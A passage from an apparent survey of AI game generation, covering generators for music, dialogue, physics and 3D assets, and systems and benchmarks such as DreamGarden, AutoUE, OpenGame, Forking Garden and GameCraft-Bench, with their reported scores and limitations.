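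Many games deal with this simply. *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* sorts its 28 tracks into five categories, picks one at random from the category that suits the player's location, and fades to a battle track when something attacks. *Proteus* turns parts of a composition on and off based on the player's location and the camera's direction.

*Procedural Music Generation Systems in Games* (Luo and Reiss, 2025) compares 20 systems that create or rearrange music during play. These systems choose notes, phrases or instruments based on the state of the game, such as the player's health, the weather or the distance to an enemy. The ten systems from published games all follow rules that a composer or sound designer worked out for each game. Only one of the ten research systems relies on rules alone. The others use neural networks, evolutionary search or random choice.

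The rules can be crude. One research system checks that a melody has no leap larger than a fifth, has at least a minimum number of small steps, and never repeats a note straight away. A melody starts at 0 and loses a point for each rule it breaks. A check like this can filter out random noise, but it would also reject a well-known tune like "Happy Birthday", which breaks at least two of the rules because it opens with a repeated note and later leaps an octave.

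To test a system properly, researchers usually have people play a game several times with different music and fill in a questionnaire after each session. Some also record heart rate or skin conductance. Luo and Reiss reviewed these studies and found no strong evidence that the research systems make games more enjoyable or immersive. They think one reason is that many of the systems reduce everything happening in the game to a single quantity, such as emotion, while a sound designer would use many. Better systems would be useful because most games have between one and four hours of music, and some people play for hundreds of hours and get sick of hearing the same tracks.

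A generator can prepare sound effects in advance because most are short recordings that the engine plays when something happens. The engine can make them quieter with distance and choose different footsteps for gravel and wood. Fixed lines of speech can also be prepared in advance. A speech synthesiser performs the line, another program can move the character's face to match, and the developers can listen to the result before release. If the game generates a character's replies during play, nobody can listen to them first, and the system also has to answer quickly and detect when the player has finished talking.

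A program can check that a recording has the right length and volume, and speech recognition can check that a synthetic actor said the right words. But a person has to judge whether a character, such as a guard, sounds frightened or bored.

### Writing

A language model writes dialogue as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. Developers can include the character's background, the quest and the history of the world in that text. Games often need a tree of dialogue instead of a single conversation, because players choose their replies. Ten choices in a row between two replies make 1,024 paths. Writers limit the number of scenes by rejoining branches, but then each shared scene has to make sense however the player reached it.

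Luo and colleagues describe KNUDGE, a test in which models write branching dialogue for the role-playing game *The Outer Worlds* based on its quests, characters and background story. A reply can read well on its own but reveal a secret too early or conflict with something on another branch. Software can catch some of these problems. If the developers store the story as a graph of scenes and mark the secrets, a program can check that the player can reach every scene and that no marked secret comes out too early.

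For long plots, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models from 2025 and earlier 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another language model then looked for contradictions and quoted the conflicting passages as evidence. The results varied a lot:

| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.11 |
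| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

For GPT-5, that is about one contradiction in every 11 stories. Across the models, contradictions were most common in factual details and the order of events. Stories written from a minimal set-up had more contradictions than stories whose prompt supplied a beginning, an outline or an ending. These counts include only the contradictions the checking model found, so the true numbers could be higher.

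The number of errors grew roughly in line with length. If that continued, a game with 500,000 words of dialogue would have about six contradictions at GPT-5's rate and 26 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which an editor could fix in an afternoon once they were found. But the test looked for conflicts only within each story, so these estimates leave out conflicts between one story-length section and another, such as a character in the last chapter forgetting what happened in the first. A script of that size is as long as 50 of these stories, and 50 sections make 1,225 pairs that could contradict each other.

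A consistent story can still bore players. People can read 9,000 words in about 40 minutes, whereas a long role-playing game has to hold their interest for 40 hours or more. There is little evidence on whether generated stories can do that. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) notes that quests and branching stories from language models can be repetitive, incoherent and culturally biased, and that researchers have paid less attention to how players experience them.

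Developers can use a generator to draft dialogue while keeping a writer in charge. Ghostwriter, a tool for drafting minor characters' lines, offers several versions, and a writer picks one. This can save typing, but the choice still depends on the writer's taste.

### Physics

The physics simulation comes with the engine. Many times a second, the engine adds the effect of gravity to each object's speed, moves the object, checks for overlaps and pushes overlapping objects apart. The remaining work is to choose the engine's settings and write code for anything it doesn't cover. Some neural networks replace both the physics simulation and the drawing of the picture by predicting the next frame of video.

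These choices can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. If an engine updates 60 times a second, a bullet travelling at 300 metres per second moves five metres between updates. It can pass through a wall 20 centimetres thick because it is never inside the wall when the engine checks for collisions. Engines have a setting that prevents this, but someone has to know to turn it on.

Objects also need a simplified shape for collisions, since testing every triangle of a detailed chair against everything else in the room would be slow. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), which generates objects for robot simulators, splits each object into convex pieces, which have no hollows or dents. In a test on 200 objects, 98.6% behaved correctly in collisions with this method, compared with 96.5% with the full visible shape, which made some contacts unstable and caused the robot to lose its grip. *Towards Physically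 Grounded Articulated 3D Assets* (2026) sets out similar tests for jointed objects, such as a cupboard with doors. These check the object's mass, whether its parts collide as they move, and whether it stays stable under gravity.

A simulation is a good automatic check, but only on physical behaviour. In the ChatGPT4PCG competitions, contestants wrote prompts to make a language model build letter-shaped structures for a game like *Angry Birds*. A simulation tested whether each structure stood up, and an image classifier tested whether it looked like the letter. A structure could pass either test and fail the other. Neither test measured whether players would enjoy knocking the structure down.

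The rules built on top of the physics are harder to check, and researchers have tried several indirect measures of quality. ScriptDoctor (2025) has a language model write small puzzle games and correct them using error messages from the compiler. It accepts a game if a solver finds a solution of more than ten moves for every level, so it would reject a clever puzzle that takes six. Mortar (2026) favours rules that help to make games in which strong game-playing programs beat weak ones, on the theory that skill should affect the result. When 14 people compared three pairs of these games, their preferences matched Mortar's ranking for two pairs and reversed it for the third.

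PlayCraft (2026) tries to give players room to improve. One agent plays a browser game from screen images, and another revises the game's code based on how the play went. After three rounds on ten games, the playing agent's improvement from its early to its late attempts rose from 12.4 to 34.3 points at the highest skill setting. No one has yet tested whether people find the revised games more engaging.

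Somebody therefore still has to hold the controller. A jump can have exactly the height in the specification and feel sluggish.

### Graphics

Most modern image generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds noise to pictures, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a description. For a portrait or a menu background, the result may be all the game needs. Pictures that players act on also have to be easy to read. Liapis points out that exaggerated drawing helps players control large mixed armies in *Warcraft II*, and a more beautiful picture could help them less. The frames of a walking animation must all show the same character.

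A 3D model is a surface made of small flat pieces, usually triangles, which artists call a mesh. AssetGen, a system from Meta, makes one from a single picture. According to Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AssetGen*, it works in four stages:

1. A diffusion model generates a compact code for the shape. From this code, a decoder can calculate how far any point in space is from the object's surface, with opposite signs for inside and outside. The surface is where the distance is zero.
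2. An algorithm covers that surface with triangles, and other programs simplify it to about 23,000 of them and remove the hidden ones. They save the fine detail that this loses in an image that tells the engine how light should fall on the surface.
3. Another program cuts the surface along seams and lays it flat, like an unfolded paper model. Artists call the result a UV map.
4. A second diffusion model paints the object from several angles. The system transfers these views to the flat map and fills in the places that none of them shows.

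The process takes about 30 seconds on data-centre chips. To evaluate AssetGen, its developer, Meta, had artists collect 195 pictures. Reviewers inspected the models in a 3D viewer without knowing which system had made them, and scored them from 1 (severe failure) to 5 (excellent). AssetGen did best, averaging 2.80 for general quality, 2.96 for geometry and 2.68 for texture, all slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3. A leading commercial system averaged 2.61, 2.86 and 2.58.

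Some of the remaining problems come from the method. One picture doesn't show the back of an object, so the system has to guess it. A picture may not show the object's size either, which matters for a door that the hero has to fit through. Topology, the way the triangles connect, is another problem. Animators want rings of edges around elbows and mouths so that the surface bends naturally, but AssetGen's algorithm doesn't account for bending when it produces triangles. Wang and colleagues say that characters may need a new mesh before anyone can animate them.

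Wu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds*, list what a 3D model needs for a developer to use it in a game engine without repairs. The mesh should have no holes, and the flat map of its surface should have no overlaps. The colours shouldn't include shadows, because the engine adds its own lighting. The model also needs a collision shape, a mass and a friction value, plus a skeleton if it will move. Developers should be able to edit all of these separately. Common benchmarks leave out much of this list, so Wu and colleagues think the benchmarks make generators look more ready than they are.

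Programs can detect many of the faults if they are given the right views of a model. Zawar and Kim (2026), in *Is This 3D Asset Usable?*, had experts label 1,234 models from an online collection as good or bad, then trained classifiers to predict the labels. With ordinary pictures of the models, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on good and bad models) of 71%, where guessing would get 50%. With pictures that showed the mesh and the seams of the flat map, it reached 85%. With the best combination of views, it caught 325 of the 368 bad models but also rejected 135 of the 866 good ones.

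To make a mesh move, riggers put a skeleton inside it and decide how much each bone pulls on each part of the surface. Generators can do this well for familiar bodies. *OmniFaceRig* (2026) reports success on 99.0% of 300 human and humanlike faces. They do worse on less standard shapes. *AniGen* (2026) compares several automatic rigging methods on a dragon and a flower. One gave the dragon's head unnecessary bones, and two others left out detailed finger joints. On the flower, two produced skeletons that didn't cover the whole plant, and another made a suitable skeleton but attached the surface so badly that the animation broke.

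*ViP-Rig* (2026) points out that the same mesh can need different skeletons for different animations, and that artists often inspect a first attempt and edit it repeatedly. People also need to judge the finished movement, and *3AGameFactory-Motion* (2026) had 30 volunteers score generated animations for qualities such as how good they looked. A good 3D model still has to work inside the game, and *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) found that coding agents rarely manage to use generated ones.

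### Where a program can judge the result

All five areas have some automatic checks, but the checks cover very different shares of the work.

| Part | What a program can check | What rests on taste |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Whether a solver or playing agent can finish them | Pacing, variety, whether the route is interesting |
| Audio | Length, volume, tempo, the words spoken | Mood, acting, whether the music becomes tiresome |
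| Writing | Whether players can reach each scene, some contradictions | Humour, character, whether anyone cares what happens |
| Physics and rules | Stability, collisions, whether the code runs and the game can be won | How the controls feel, whether the rules are fun |
| Graphics | Holes, overlaps, number of triangles, many usability faults | Style, clarity, whether movement looks alive |

A reliable check makes even a poor generator useful. If one small puzzle in 20 is solvable, the system needs an average of 20 attempts to produce a solvable one. It can run all night without supervision, as long as solvability is the only requirement.

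Generators that need a person to judge each result could still save a studio a great deal of labour. Watching each of the roughly 600,000 character animations in *Grand Theft Auto VI* for one minute would take 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of one person's work, while the whole game took thousands of person-years. But a machine would not have made such a game alone, and a minute would not be long enough to see whether each animation suited its scene.

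Programs can take over some judgements from people. Zawar and Kim needed only 1,234 labels to build a checker that catches 88% of the bad models. The same approach might work for judging whether a game is fun, but the labels would take far longer to collect, because an expert can inspect a model of a chair in minutes and may have to play a game for hours.

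## Systems that join several generators

A studio with the best available generator for each part of a game would still have to make the parts fit together. In *Orchestrating Game Generation*, Liapis, Yannakakis and colleagues (2019) call this the central challenge in generating games with AI. They argue that researchers' habit of building generators for one kind of content has held back the generation of complete games. Someone writing a map generator for the strategy game *StarCraft* can ignore the units' cost and speed, the story's progression between maps and the tiles' colours, because people have already decided them. A program that makes the whole game has to decide these things too, and check that they fit together, such as whether the pictures suit the rules.

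Liapis and colleagues also think that fully automating the judgment of whether the parts fit would take human-level intelligence. That is close to saying that making a whole game requires general intelligence, but they also list shortcuts. People can write down in advance which things belong together. Generators can label their output, so that a "medieval" castle gets "medieval" music. Programs can learn common combinations from existing games, and a person can step in when the result is wrong. These shortcuts limit which games a system can make. A system that relies on labels, for example, can only handle themes that somebody has labelled.

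### Top-down and bottom-up coordination

Liapis and colleagues describe two opposite ways to coordinate generators, both borrowed from music. In the top-down scheme, a composer writes every part and the musicians play it as written. For a game, the score is replaced by a short description, which they call a frame, such as a 3D horror game with claustrophobic levels and foreboding sound, set in a castle where enemies chase the player. A director program for each facet turns the frame into narrower instructions. The art director, for example, might specify stone textures, narrow corridors, creepy statues and undead monsters. Simple generators then make these pieces, and the directors put them together.

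The generators at the bottom need little intelligence because their instructions leave little to decide. Most of the difficulty is in inventing the frame and interpreting it well. A strict top-down system also can't revise earlier decisions. If the art director turns the castle into a flying fortress, the audio director may keep requesting music for a medieval throne room. The system can avoid this by letting directors change the frame and passing each change on to the others.

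In the bottom-up scheme, each generator puts a rough draft into a shared workspace, reads the other drafts and adjusts its own until they agree. Six generators need only six links to the workspace, compared with 15 if they exchanged data directly. But every generator must be able to produce many styles, and either the generators or a separate checker must judge whether a piece of music suits a level. Liapis and colleagues thought that an automated playtester able to take account of pictures and story was beyond the next decade of research.

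They also suggest compromises, such as adding one feature at a time together with everything it affects. If a system adds climbing, it also needs walls to climb, a climbing animation and a sound. If it can't produce a suitable animation, it goes back to the previous version, so a failed feature can't damage parts that already work. However, the system may throw away much of what it makes. Liapis and colleagues argue that the rules should be made before the levels, pictures and detailed story, even if the idea for the game came from a song or a book.

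### Early systems with hand-made connections

Game-O-Matic was a tool for journalists to make small games about the news. The user drew a diagram of people and things connected by verbs, such as "man eats burgers". The user had to choose each verb from a long prepared list, because the program had hand-written rules for turning those verbs into game mechanics. From "man eats burgers" it could make a game in which the player is a burger running away from men, or one in which the player is the man and wins by touching every burger.

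When several verbs together produced a game that nobody could finish, the program changed the rules using whichever of its stored recipes fitted best. It found pictures by running a Google image search for each name in the diagram. The user's miniature story therefore determined the rules and the pictures, but it had much less effect on the level, where the program did little more than place the objects.

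ANGELINA went through many versions between 2011 and 2016. The one that Liapis and colleagues review made simple platform games, in which the player runs and jumps between ledges. The program took a story from the *Guardian* website, estimated its mood from the language, and chose background pictures and sounds to match. A negative article about British politics might produce a picture of a sad prime minister, but the article had no effect on the level.

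AudioInSpace connected its parts much more tightly. It is a space shooter with two small neural networks, one for the weapons and one for the music, that feed into each other. The weapon network takes the music's current pitch and a bullet's position, and sets the bullet's movement and colour. The music network takes the bullet's colour, where and when the player fired it, and whether it hit anything, and sets the pitch and length of the next note. The player chooses a favourite from 12 weapons, and the system evolves new ones from that choice.

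The player also judges how well a weapon and its music fit together. The system doesn't need to measure this, because the player can choose something else if the match is bad. However, the player can't easily tell whether the music is currently affecting the weapon or the reverse. The networks also don't handle the levels or story.

In these three systems, the designers decided beforehand which facet would influence which. Most of the nine systems that Liapis and colleagues compare work this way. Eight of the nine generate levels and six generate some kind of narrative, although "narrative" can mean as little as the mood of a news article. They class only Ludi, which designed *Yavalath*, as truly bottom-up. Ludi evolves a board and a set of rules together, has two artificial players try each game, and scores the game on 57 features of their play. Liapis and colleagues also consider Ludi the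 only one of the nine that generates complete games, though its board games have few parts to join.

### DreamGarden: a plan that grows from one prompt

Later systems start from a written request and let a language model choose many of the steps. *DreamGarden* (Earle, Parajuli and Banburski-Fahey, 2024) presents an assistant that turns a prompt such as "dragons fighting over a big hill" into a 3D scene in Unreal Engine. A planning model first rewrites the prompt as a game outline with a few broad steps. It then splits each step into smaller ones until each branch of the plan ends in a job for one of four modules. One module writes code for objects and their behaviour, and another writes code that builds shapes such as terrain. The other two supply 3D models, one by generating them from a description and the other by searching a library of models made by people. The modules do the jobs in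 order, and later jobs can use what earlier ones produced.

The system mostly checks code. If the code doesn't compile, another model reads the error log and suggests a fix. If it runs, the system takes six screenshots in the first six seconds. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, passes or fails the scene. After a fixed number of failures, the system moves on to the next job.

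This is a top-down scheme with a much more flexible composer than Game-O-Matic had, but the composer often made poor plans. For a sheep on a grassy hillside, it sometimes created separate jobs for the sheep's body parts. It also planned work that none of the system's modules could do. One participant in a small study asked for a game like *Super Mario Bros.* in the style of *Minecraft*. The composer dropped the style as it split the work into smaller jobs, so the system made generic characters. The participant could find the step where this happened because the interface shows the plan as an editable tree.

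The study had ten participants, all from the researchers' own organisation. Several thought the plans would be useful even if DreamGarden couldn't carry them out. One said that the system "doesn't really work" but was fun to watch. The test was hard, because participants had about 25 minutes with a system that normally took about an hour to work through a prompt. But Earle and colleagues still conclude that DreamGarden often struggles to generate complex simulations by itself. They also describe its output as "0-player simulations", in which objects can interact but the player has no rules or goal, so DreamGarden assembled parts of a game without making a game.

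### AutoUE: playable scenes in Unreal Engine

Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoUE*, use the same engine but fix more of the process in advance. A language model first separates the user's description into what the scene contains and what the player can do there. Five agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions and tools, then take over:

1. The retrieval agent finds a 3D model for each object in a library of more than 858,000.
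2. The scene agent arranges the objects using Unreal's own procedural generation tool, which works from a diagram of connected boxes.
3. The gameplay agent writes code for general functions such as dialogue or an inventory, starting with those that others depend on.
4. The interaction agent connects objects to these functions, so that picking up a backpack adds it to the inventory.
5. The testing agent walks the player's character to the objects, tries the interactions, and saves logs and screenshots.

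AutoUE restricts most of these steps. The scene agent has two standard patterns, one for large objects such as buildings and one for small scattered objects such as rocks, which must be placed clear of the large ones. The system also looks up the engine's documentation for each box in the diagram. When Yin and colleagues removed the two patterns, the share of correct connections between boxes fell from 100% to 64%.

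The code depended even more on such help. The coding agents normally receive templates, a list of the engine's requirements and a record of which functions depend on which. When Yin and colleagues removed any one of these, the code failed to compile at every level of difficulty they tested. The language model still planned the functions well without this help, scoring above 8 out of 10, but it couldn't turn its plans into working code for Unreal.

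The test consisted of 20 short descriptions. A typical easy one describes a fenced training yard with a dummy to hit, a weapon to pick up and an instructor standing near the fence. The full AutoUE system averaged 9.90 out of 10 for scenes, 8.25 for gameplay and 7.78 for visuals.

These scores are hard to interpret. The language model that awarded them, Qwen-Plus, was also the default model for generating the games. It judged the scenes from build logs and diagrams, and the gameplay largely from code, so a game could get a high score without anyone playing it. Scenes for hard tasks even scored slightly higher than those for medium ones, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the judge giving more credit for complicated diagrams. The results are good evidence that AutoUE can produce scenes and code that run together, but not that people would want to play the games. Yin and colleagues also couldn't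 compare AutoUE with DreamGarden, because DreamGarden's code isn't public.

### OpenGame: templates and remembered repairs

Unreal is awkward for a language model because people do much of the work in it through menus and visual editors. *OpenGame* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Phaser, a free engine for 2D browser games that a programmer can control entirely through code. OpenGame is a coding agent that makes a game from a written description in six phases.

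The agent first classifies the game by its physics. It treats a game as a platformer if a character falls when there is no ground underneath, so *Angry Birds* counts as one, though most people would call it a puzzle game. The agent then copies a template for that class and writes a design document listing the settings and every picture and sound the game needs. Image and video models produce the pictures and animations, while a language model writes the music as text notation, which another program converts into sound. An ordinary program turns a map made of typed characters into a level. Finally, the agent adds code for this particular game and builds, tests and repairs the result.

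This order partly follows the 2019 advice to settle the rules early. It also has the agent read the exact names of all the files before it writes the code that uses them. Otherwise, a game can fail because the code refers to a picture called "hero_run" when the file is called "hero_running".

OpenGame keeps a record of past errors, with each one's cause and a fix that worked. It also saves useful pieces of finished games as templates. It started with one bare project and built up five families of templates, for side-view games with gravity, top-down games with free movement, games played on a grid, games where enemies follow paths, and games made mostly of menus or cards. The record and the templates give the agent a limited form of long-term memory, even though the underlying model doesn't change.

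Jiang and colleagues tested it on 150 requests, with three attempts at each. An automated evaluation ran the games in a browser and scored them out of 100 for build health (whether they load and run without serious errors), visual usability and intent alignment (how much of the request they fulfilled). A vision-language model judged intent alignment and part of visual usability. The comparison included Cursor, a commercial code editor with a general coding agent.

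| Set-up | Build health | Visual usability | Intent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without an agent | 58.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Cursor | 66.8 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenGame | 72.4 | 67.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B in OpenGame | 62.8 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GameCoder-27B in OpenGame | 63.9 | 57.0 | 54.1 |

GameCoder-27B is a version of the Qwen model that Jiang and colleagues trained further on game code. The scores are averages over valid runs only, which exclude games that failed to build, crashed on loading or never showed a picture, so they make every system look more reliable than it is. Newer models would probably do better, but even the best set-up here left about 35% of the requirements, weighted by importance, partly or wholly unmet.

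Results also varied by genre. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenGame scored 76.8 for intent alignment on platformers and 71.4 on shooters, but only 58.2 on strategy games and 52.6 on puzzle and menu-based games. Jiang and colleagues think this is because faults in game logic often produce no error message. A screenshot may show a character falling through the floor, but a matching puzzle that fails to remove a row of three can keep running normally, leaving the agent with no sign of the fault.

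The templates probably limit originality as well. The agent's instructions for writing the design document allow only behaviours that the template already supports, and state that anything else will stop the game compiling. This rule prevents many errors, but a designer who wants a new kind of movement has to change the template first.

### Forking Garden: one signal for the whole game

DreamGarden lost the *Minecraft* style because each step of its plan passed on only part of the original intention. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Forking Garden, a system designed to prevent this kind of loss. It turns a storyline and a main character into a branching series of dungeon levels. Every scene gets two scores between 0 and 1, Rise for improving fortunes and Fall for worsening ones. A language model and a program that detects emotion in text produce these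 scores, which stay with the scene through every later step.

The system first writes 12 possible scenes for the story. It writes them independently, so that an early scene in a forest doesn't lead it to set all the others there. Then it links them by comparing each scene with possible successors. A successor ranks higher if it shares characters or objects with the scene before it, if its mood matches the mood predicted to come next, and if the change isn't too abrupt. A language model chooses plausible successors from the ten best candidates. The system keeps paths that fit one of six story shapes, such as "Cinderella", in which the hero's fortunes rise, fall and rise again.

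A scene's threat is its Fall score minus its Rise score. A scene with a Fall score of 0.7 and a Rise score of 0.2 has a threat of 0.5, so it gets more and stronger enemies and an objective such as surviving an attack. A scene with a negative threat is more likely to involve exploring or talking to someone, and it gives stronger rewards.

The same number controls how the game adapts to the player. After each level, the system works out a performance score S, which is positive if the player kept most of their health and took few hits. It then multiplies the pressure from enemies by

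M = 1 + κSα.

Here κ is a constant, and α depends on the scene and the player. In Fall scenes, α is 1 for players who are doing well and 0.5 for those who are struggling. In Rise scenes, it is 0.4 and 1, respectively. If κ were 0.5, a made-up value, a player with a score of 0.6 would face 30% more pressure in a Fall scene but only 12% more in a Rise scene. A player with a score of −0.6 would face 15% less pressure in a Fall scene and 30% less in a Rise scene. The game thus adapts to both players without changing whether a scene is dangerous or restful.

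Forking Garden also tracks which facts are true on every path to a scene and which are true on only some. Without this, a character might mention a meeting the player skipped.

Wen and colleagues tested the system on ten storylines. A simple fighting program that couldn't read the threat scores played each scene 12 times, and it took more damage in scenes with higher threat. This was expected, since those scenes have more and stronger enemies, but it confirms that the story's mood still affects the finished level. Writing the scenes independently also produced more variety: the number of different characters and objects averaged 67.8% of the number of mentions, compared with 26.1% when the system based each scene on the previous one. More variety isn't always better, because a story that introduced new characters and objects in every scene and never mentioned them again would score 100%.

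In a study with 16 people, players noticed differences between Rise and Fall scenes, some much more than others. Some described a change in tension or difficulty, while others thought mainly of the story. This suggests that one number can usefully connect a plot with enemies, goals and rewards. But a single number for danger doesn't measure whether a joke belongs at a funeral or a song fits the period. Wen and colleagues also build every game on the same dungeon-combat engine, so their system doesn't need to invent the basic rules each time.

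### Whether the coordinator has become more general

| System | What it makes or selects | What coordinates the parts | Who or what judges the result | Size of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-O-Matic | Rules, pictures, simple level set-up | The user's diagram, hand-written rules and repair recipes | A program checks whether the rules can work | Simple arcade game |
| ANGELINA (news version) | Pictures, sounds, levels | The mood and words of an article, except for the levels | Liapis and colleagues describe no check of the whole game | Simple platform game |
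| AudioInSpace | Weapons and their colours, music | Two neural networks that affect each other | The player, during play | Space shooter with a fixed basic design |
| DreamGarden | 3D models, layout, object behaviour | A language model that splits up a plan | Error logs, a vision-language model, the user | 3D scene without a goal |
| AutoUE | Scenes from existing 3D models, rules, interactions | A fixed sequence of language-model agents | Automated tests and a language model | One scene with a few things to do |
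| OpenGame | Pictures, sound, levels, rules | A coding agent with templates | Automated tests and a vision-language model | Small 2D browser game |
| Forking Garden | Story, encounters, goals, pictures | Rise and Fall scores, language models | Path checks, a fighting program, 16 players | Branching set of dungeon levels |

The coordinators now accept a wider range of input. Game-O-Matic needed a verb from its list. A Rogue Dream, another system in the 2019 review, picked an ability at random when it couldn't match a verb to one it knew. A language model can suggest a mechanic for almost any verb and can take a whole paragraph about the game someone wants. This somewhat supports the objection that joining specialists only moves general ability into the coordinator, since a broad model now does work that used to require a hand-written table for each kind of game.

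The broad language model now also does some of the specialized generators' work. AutoUE uses the same language model for planning, coding and testing. In OpenGame, a language model writes the music, and in Forking Garden, one draws the characters by writing code for shapes. These systems are weak evidence that narrow generators are enough, because they are closer to one fairly general model doing several jobs with help from model libraries, image generators and ordinary programs.

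Researchers have also restricted what the model can do, rather than relying only on a more general coordinator. The later systems work better when the model has less freedom, as AutoUE's failures to compile show most clearly. OpenGame's results help separate the contribution of a general coding tool from that of knowledge about games. Putting Claude Sonnet 4.6 into Cursor, a general coding tool, raised intent alignment by 8.6 points. Moving it from Cursor to OpenGame, which includes knowledge about games, added another 6.2. When Jiang and colleagues made OpenGame write its code from scratch instead of filling in templates, its score fell to 53.5, lower than Cursor's.

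The choice of model mattered about as much as the framework. Replacing the small Qwen model in OpenGame with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised intent alignment by 15.3 points, while adding the OpenGame framework to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised it by 14.8. The small model with the framework scored almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it. On this test at least, developers could make up for a less capable model by doing more of the work in advance, if they knew roughly what kinds of game people would ask for.

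The range of requests has grown much more than the games have. OpenGame covers more facets than Game-O-Matic did, but both make small 2D games, and the most ambitious 3D system produces a single scene with a few objects the player can use. None of these tests required a system to keep hours of content consistent or to add a feature to a large game without breaking the rest.

Automated judges now work on more kinds of games too, since a vision-language model can evaluate a screenshot of almost any game. But DreamGarden's judge covers only the first six seconds, and OpenGame's can miss a broken puzzle that looks normal. The published evaluations of AutoUE and OpenGame don't include people's ratings of how fun the games were.

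## Tests of coding agents in a game engine

The developers of AutoUE and OpenGame mostly tested their own systems on their own sets of requests, so the results are hard to compare. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 140 game descriptions to seven coding agents, which are language models with tools to write, run and repair programs. Each agent had to turn every description into a complete 2D game in Godot, an open-source engine that stores its scenes as text.

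The descriptions cover 15 families of games. Platformers (19), strategy games (17) and business-management games (16) are the most common, and there are four each of racing, sports and idle games. One description is for a dark-fantasy tactics game in which a small, outnumbered squad fights on a grid. The game must have a title screen, a briefing, several battlefields, squad members with different abilities, enemies that try to outflank the player, and a result screen with the option to retry.

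The agent has two hours and a tool for taking screenshots of its game. It also gets a library of free pictures, tiles and fonts, so it mostly has to choose and arrange art rather than make it, as a studio would have to.

### How the scoring works

The agent submits the game with one to ten recordings of key presses and mouse clicks, each up to 20 seconds long. A checking program launches the game, and the score is zero if the game doesn't start or none of the recordings can be read. Otherwise, the program starts a fresh copy of the game for each recording, replays the input and films the screen. A judge model, GPT-5.5, looks at two frames per second and scores each item of a hidden rubric from 0 to 1.

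Twelve experienced players each wrote game descriptions and a rubric of up to 24 requirements for each. They then built a rough version of each game to confirm that a recording could show every requirement. To earn full marks, a game must be as good as a publishable vertical slice (a short, polished sample of a full game).

The items fall into four categories, and the total score is

Score = BUILD × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A).

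BUILD is 1 if the game and at least one recording work, and 0 if not. The letters stand for the four categories below, shown with the results of Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the original test:

| Category | What the judge looks for | Weight | Opus 4.7 | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core mechanics (M) | The basic actions, rules and goals work | 0.15 | 55.34 | 8.30 |
| Content depth (D) | Variety, progression, later stages of play | 0.35 | 39.48 | 13.82 |
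| Functional visuals (V) | The player can see what is happening and what to do | 0.15 | 42.78 | 6.42 |
| Art and presentation (A) | The game has a consistent, finished look | 0.35 | 36.86 | 12.90 |

The weighted scores add up to 41.44, but the published total is 41.46. Rounding explains only part of this gap, and the rest seems to come from the visual novels. The default weights give them a score of 43.20, but their published score is 43.60, so at least one of those tasks probably uses different weights.

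Content and art make up 70% of the score, so a prototype with perfect rules and a clear display but no marks for content or art would get 30%. The categories also overlap. In the tactics game, moving a unit earns at most half marks for mechanics if the unit is a plain coloured shape.

Because the benchmark uses the agents' own recordings, its checking program doesn't have to work out how to play 140 different games, which current systems do imperfectly. The survey by Luo and colleagues (a different team from the benchmark's) cites a test on 20 games in which playtesting agents succeeded at least once in ten tries between 68% and 76% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The agents failed mostly on precise timing and small buttons.

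But the recordings also let each agent choose which parts of the game the judge sees, up to 200 seconds of play. A recording may start from a prepared situation, such as a late battle, so a game could earn marks for a final level that no player can reach from the title screen. Whether players can get from one part to the next is one of the main things testers need to check in a long game.

### Scores at launch and since

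When they published the benchmark in June 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues concluded that agents often produce recognisable mechanics but are far from reliably making complete games. Newer models do much better, according to results that Luo and colleagues collected for their survey:

| Model | Mechanics | Depth | Functional visuals | Art | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.76 | 28.07 | 33.66 | 27.99 | 30.65 |
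| GPT-5.5 | 54.36 | 38.61 | 41.84 | 32.94 | 39.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.34 | 39.48 | 42.78 | 36.86 | 41.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.50 | 56.10 | 64.80 | 57.00 | 60.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.75 | 63.31 | 68.04 | 70.11 | 68.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.99 | 68.74 | 77.83 | 78.07 | 75.86 |

The best score rose by 34 points within a few months. The scores are averages, so Astra's 75.86 doesn't mean that it finished three-quarters of its games. They also come without margins of error, and small differences between models may be due to chance.

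The newer models are weakest on content depth. Astra and the next five models all scored lowest there, whereas Opus 4.7 scored lowest on art. From Opus 4.7 to Astra, the art score rose by 41 points and the depth score by 29. Weak content depth is a bigger problem for large games, which need far more content.

Scores varied a lot between game families. Opus 4.7 scored about 57 on horror and idle games but only 34 on card games, where the judge gave it 18 for functional visuals.

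Some low scores reflect missing files more than poor games. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2.15, largely because it often did not supply the recordings it was instructed to. In a later experiment that ran it with different software, it scored 26.90 on a subset of 45 tasks. The subset seems easier, since GPT-5.5 scored about ten points higher on it than on the full test, but that accounts for less than half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain.

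Making more tool calls didn't reliably produce better games either. MiMo-V2.5-Pro made a median of 128 calls per task, and the number of calls had almost no correlation with the score (0.016). It wrote most of its files before testing anything, then spent a long time running commands.

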